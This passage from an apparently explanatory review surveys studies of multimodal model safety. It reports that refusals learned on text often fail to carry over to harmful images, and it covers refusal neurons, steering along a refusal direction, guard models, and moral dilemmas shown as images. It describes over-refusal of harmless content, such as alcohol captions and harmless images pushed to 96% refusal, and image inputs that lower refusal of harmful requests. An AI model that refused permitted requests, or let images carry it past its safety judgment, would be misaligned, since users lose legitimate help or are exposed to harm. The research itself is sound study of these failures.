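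These failures need different repairs. A better image encoder could help a model recognize a bomb in an image, but it would do little for a model that describes the bomb correctly and then explains how to build it.

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models seemed safe on harmful requests in certain languages only because they had not understood the requests. They answered with repetitive filler or descriptions of images that did not exist. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore weak evidence of good values unless the model understood what it was asked.

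### Refusals that do not reach images

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the transfer of refusals directly in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 images of seven kinds, such as guns, blood and pornography, and had a captioning model describe each one. They then gave three multimodal models either the image or its caption and asked for a description of the harmful content. The table shows how often two of the models avoided a harmful answer, in percent:

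| Content | LLaVA-1.6, text | LLaVA-1.6, image | Qwen-VL-Chat, text | Qwen-VL-Chat, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 11.7 | 0.6 | 33.9 | 1.5 |
| Pornography | 26.8 | 1.1 | 70.6 | 4.2 |
| Alcohol | 32.0 | 0.3 | 83.3 | 5.5 |
| Guns | 51.9 | 2.0 | 86.9 | 5.7 |
| Knives | 43.1 | 1.2 | 88.7 | 5.4 |

The third model, InstructBLIP, showed the same pattern. The language models inside these systems had similar scores on text before they were connected to an image encoder, so adding images left their behaviour on text almost unchanged, but that behaviour did not extend to images.

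These figures show inconsistency, but they don't always show which response was right. Refusing to describe a photograph of a glass of wine would be excessive, and Qwen-VL-Chat's high refusal rate on captions about alcohol may be excessive too. Refusal rates also don't show whether a model failed to recognise the content, judge it or act on that judgment.

*MMAligner* (2026) compares unsafe requests written entirely in text with equivalent requests that include an image. Including an image lowered the refusal rate by an average of 31.6 percentage points across four open models, and by 26 and 22 points in two other models. Another language model checked whether the answers addressed the harmful request or missed its point, and *MMAligner* concludes from this that the models had mostly understood what the user wanted. Misunderstanding is therefore an unlikely cause of the drop in refusals,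 but the models could still be misjudging the request or failing to act on a correct judgment.

### Newer models and words inside pictures

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of the image and the request in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They gave ten models about 11,300 combinations each of eight image conditions and three kinds of request. One request was neutral and simply asked for the steps of the activity in the image, so any harm had to come from the image. Some images showed a harmful scene, and others contained a harmful request as written words. The table shows refusal rates for six of the models, in percent:

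| Model | Harmful written request, no image | Neutral request, harmful scene | Neutral request, harmful words in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking version | 98.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 79.2 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Every model refused requests more often when the harmful content was written in the picture than when it was shown in the scene, probably because the model could read the words and process them like any other text. But several newer models also refused about nine in ten requests in which only the scene was harmful. This is far above the rates that Xu and colleagues measured in older models, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The best and worst models in the table are both natively multimodal,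 so training on images from the start did not guarantee good results.

Models refused 3.5% to 41.6% of the time when a harmful image accompanied an unrelated, harmless question. Answering a harmless question is usually correct, and Li and colleagues themselves count these refusals as excessive, yet they also take the low rates as evidence that images alone rarely trigger refusal.

They also looked for the neurons responsible for refusal, where a neuron is a single number that the network computes at one of its layers. They replaced each candidate's value with its average over harmless requests and checked whether refusal became less likely. This identified 48 to 130 neurons per model for harmful text, less than 0.01% of the total. Setting all of them to these averages lowered refusal of harmful text by 9 to 33 points. The same search with harmful images found between zero and nine neurons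 per model, and changing them had no consistent effect.

Disabling the text neurons also made the models refuse less when the input included images, so refusals caused by pictures apparently pass through components that handle refusal of text. Pictures activate this path less reliably than words do.

### A refusal direction computed from text

D'Incà and colleagues used this shared path to make models refuse unsafe images without any unsafe images for training. They collected hidden states from harmful written requests that a model had refused and from harmless ones it had answered. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a refusal direction $d$. For a new input with hidden state $h$, they computed

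$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. An input that already points towards refusal moves further that way, and one that points away moves further away.

They applied this direction, which came entirely from text, to Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B while the models captioned safe and unsafe images. At most layers, the models refused more of the unsafe images. Of these studies, this one provides the clearest evidence of transfer from text to images.

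But the method also made models refuse harmless images. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of them. D'Incà and colleagues found that hidden states for images share a component that points towards refusal regardless of what the image shows. The modality gap in CLIP can misplace a classifier's threshold in a similar way.

Centring also helps here. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state of images filled with random colours. Suppose the score $h \cdot d$ is 5 for a violent picture, 4 for a picture of a picnic and 4.5 on average for the coloured images. Before centring, both pictures have positive scores and appear to warrant refusal. Afterwards, they score 0.5 and −0.5, so the final method, which changes only inputs with positive scores, changes only the violent picture. The coloured images contain no scenes, so subtracting their average is unlikely to remove the harmful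 content.

The full method also worked on video, with a reported 59.4% gain in refusals on one test for Qwen3-VL. In this study, unsafe images were already separable from safe ones inside the model, which suggests that the models failed mainly because they made too little use of this information when choosing a response.

### Proposed causes and repairs

Xu and colleagues propose an earlier cause. They located the layers at which words of apology start to become more likely. At those layers, the hidden states of an image and its caption were much less similar than CLIP's vectors for the same pair. When they added the caption's average hidden state to the image's hidden states, the models refused more often, especially when they added it at those layers. This fits their explanation that the later layers cannot interpret the image correctly, but does not prove it, because the added state also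 gives the model information from the caption, which could cause refusals by itself.

Their repair adds a term to the usual training loss that pulls the hidden states of each image towards those of a machine-written caption, guided by related text retrieved from a large collection. The resulting model avoided harmful answers for 21% of the unsafe images on average, compared with less than 1% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. Given captions instead of the images, the language model alone avoided harmful answers for 34%. The repair therefore extended much of a fairly weak safety mechanism from text to images, without labelled unsafe images and with little change in performance on ordinary image tasks.

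Other researchers blame attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to a hidden state. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured attention at the layers linked to refusal. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention given to text, while dangerous parts of images received 2.98% of the attention given to the image. These percentages are hard to compare directly because an image can contain many more pieces than a sentence has words. The study also compared text that the models had refused with images that they had failed to refuse, which would tend to exaggerate the difference.

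In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B the same question about making the item in the image, using pictures of both harmless and dangerous objects. The model's attention to the objects was low, and its hidden states for the two groups were hard to tell apart. Adding a short written description of the picture increased both the attention to the objects and the separation between the two groups, but a general safety warning alone did not.

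The description worked best when the model still had the image. The method therefore resembles a cascade, except that image details missing from the description can still affect the result. This finding also suggests that part of the problem arises when the model connects the image to the question, before it decides whether to refuse.

### Guard models and the direction of transfer

A guard model labels the inputs or outputs of another AI system as safe or unsafe, so its results depend on whether it recognised and judged the content correctly, not on whether it refused a request. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained guards for text, images, video and audio in *OMNIGUARD*, which is separate from the project by Verma and colleagues. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts all four types of input, and used more than 210,000 examples with safety labels and written explanations.

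To test transfer, they trained guards on three modalities and tested them on the fourth. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The first column comes from a separate comparison in the paper, so its test sets may not match the others exactly:

| Modality tested | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, no guard training | Trained without this modality | Trained with this modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 56.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
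| Video | 66.5 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Text | 66.6 | 84.7 | 88.1 |

Leaving out a modality lowered scores by at most a few points, and the guards still did much better than the original model. The text scores are doubtful because the finished 7B guard averages only 77.2% on text elsewhere in the paper. The reported overall averages of 81.8% and 79.4% exclude audio. With audio included, they are 77.5% and 75.8%, so the average loss is still about two points.

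This is good evidence that safety training can carry over to a new modality, but it does not show that training on text alone would be enough for images, because the guard tested on images had also trained on video, which consists of images. The audio results are clearer evidence of transfer from text. Zhu and colleagues found that leaving text out of training made the guard worse at judging written requests that a speech generator had read aloud.

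Synthetic speech like this is an easy case. The finished 7B guard had an F1 score of 87.8% on it, but only 43.7% on the real English recordings from MuTox.

Verma and colleagues trained a small classifier on the hidden states of the layer with the highest $U$ score. It correctly classified 88.3% of harmful inputs that included images and 93.1% of harmful spoken inputs. Neither result tests a classifier trained only on text, because the training data for images consisted of 3,024 harmful and 517 harmless pairs of images and requests, and the training data for audio was text converted to speech.

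The harmful and harmless training pairs also came from different collections, so the classifier could have learned to tell the collections apart by style. The image tests appear to contain only harmful inputs, and if so, they can't measure false alarms. Verma and colleagues demonstrate transfer only between languages. A classifier trained on about half of 73 languages and ciphers was 81.9% accurate on the rest.

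Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report transfer in the opposite direction in *SafeAtlas-VL*. They trained a guard on 1.5 million examples that all included an image. Their 8B model averaged an F1 score of 83.7% on four text-only tests, compared with 82.5% for the best guard built specifically for text.

About 85% of the training examples paired the image with a written request, and many of those also included a written reply. The model therefore learned to judge text accompanied by an image and was then tested on text alone, so the result is not clear evidence of transfer from images to text. One of the three models that labelled the requests and replies was a text-only guard, and the underlying Qwen3-VL model had already learned from large amounts of text. Wang and colleagues also set each test's threshold using its validation examples where these existed, so not every result is strictly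 zero-shot.

The same 8B guard still did worse on images, scoring 71.7% on those from LlavaGuard's test set, even though it had trained on hundreds of thousands of images.

### The same dilemma in words and pictures

Labelling something unsafe requires only a coarse judgment. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested finer ones in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. Their Moral Dilemma Simulation contains 84,240 samples based on 23 dilemmas, and presents each in three ways:

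- In text mode, the model receives a short written description.
- In image mode, it receives a picture in the style of a video game, with the description written inside it.
- In caption mode, it first describes the picture and copies out the words, then decides using only what it wrote.

One part of the test has 2,105 samples and varies only the number of lives at stake, from sacrificing ten people to save one to sacrificing one to save ten. In text mode, Llama 3.2 90B's probability of choosing to act rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 across this range. In image mode, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. LLaVA-v1.6-34B changed even more between modes, from almost never acting in text mode to almost always acting in image mode, regardless of the numbers. Caption mode gave results similar to text mode for most of the six models.

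Images also affected how models treated self-interest. For LLaVA, a personal benefit to the decision-maker multiplied the odds of acting by about 0.84 in text mode and 1.58 in image mode. In conflicts between self-interest and loyalty to friends, images made models more likely to choose self-interest.

The models' preferences about whom to save also weakened. In text mode, they strongly preferred saving humans over animals, young people over old people, and civilians over criminals. In image mode, most of these preferences moved close to zero. Yang and colleagues treat this as a loss of values, which is convincing for humans and animals but less so for some others, such as saving women over men, where equal treatment may be better.

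Another result seems to contradict this one. In a version of the trolley problem, the people's characteristics accounted for 58% of the explained influence on Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions in caption mode and 95% in image mode. This increase doesn't show that the model's preferences between groups became stronger, because the figures are shares of a total and can also rise when the number of lives matters less.

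All six models could transcribe the words in the pictures with more than 95% similarity, so they could read the dilemma. The study therefore mostly isolates a failure of judgment, though recognition errors may also have contributed because the check did not cover the drawn characters. Caption mode removed the picture but also gave the models an extra step to write out the facts, which may itself have helped them.

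The effect on moral judgment may be one case of pictures distracting these models in general. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how concrete words are and how easily they bring an image to mind. Adding photographs often made the models' ratings agree less with people's, most of all when the picture was least relevant. Telling the models to consider only the text reduced the problem.

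Images do not always make models' choices worse. *ABHBench* (2026) compares a written dilemma about sacrificing an android for information with a similar scene, with images, from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Nine of 12 models chose differently in the two versions. Several larger models, including GPT-4o and o3, were much less willing to sacrifice the android in the game version. That version also has more story, so the images may not be the only cause. The study used a lenient significance threshold, at which about one of the 12 models would differ by chance.

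In the Moral Dilemma Simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent between text and images than most of the other models, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the 8B version. But Gemini refused many dilemmas in text and caption modes and almost none in image mode. A model can therefore weigh the number of lives similarly in text and images but still lose its tendency to refuse when given images.

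### Whether the judgment depends on the picture

A model can reach the right verdict without using the picture. To test for this, Park and colleagues asked the people who rated the actions in *MM-SCALE* whether they had based each rating on the text, the image or both. For 82% of the actions, most raters said the image mattered.

In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from a stranger. The action sounds risky in text, but the picture shows a visibly overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place, and raters found the action neutral. A model that judges only the words would probably rate the action too harshly.

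Six models, including three proprietary ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 5. All six scored at least 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking across the dataset. But when two actions for the same image had average human ratings at least one point apart, the models ranked the more acceptable action higher in only 53% to 62% of cases, against 50% for guessing. A single human rater agreed with the order implied by two others 71.8% of the time.

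Tied ratings, which earned half credit, may explain part of the models' low accuracy. A model that often gives two actions the same whole-number rating stays near 50% even if it never reverses their order. Asking the models to reason step by step produced more ties and did not reliably help.

The models' explanations suggest that they recognised more in the images than they used. Another model checked the explanations for actions that people had needed the image to judge, and found that 54% to 79% relied only on the text or on no clear evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, although it almost never invented visual details. These figures are approximate because the checking model agreed with human annotators on only 71.5% of a sample.

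The researchers also replaced the image with a grey patch and asked again. The rating often stayed the same, even when the model's original explanation had seemed to depend on the image. Together, these results point mainly to a failure of judgment, because the models could describe the scene but gave it too little weight.

Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, is among the newest models in these studies, so the results may not hold for models released later that year. However, greater general ability may not be enough to fix the problem. On pairs of actions for the same image, the three proprietary models did no better overall than open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.
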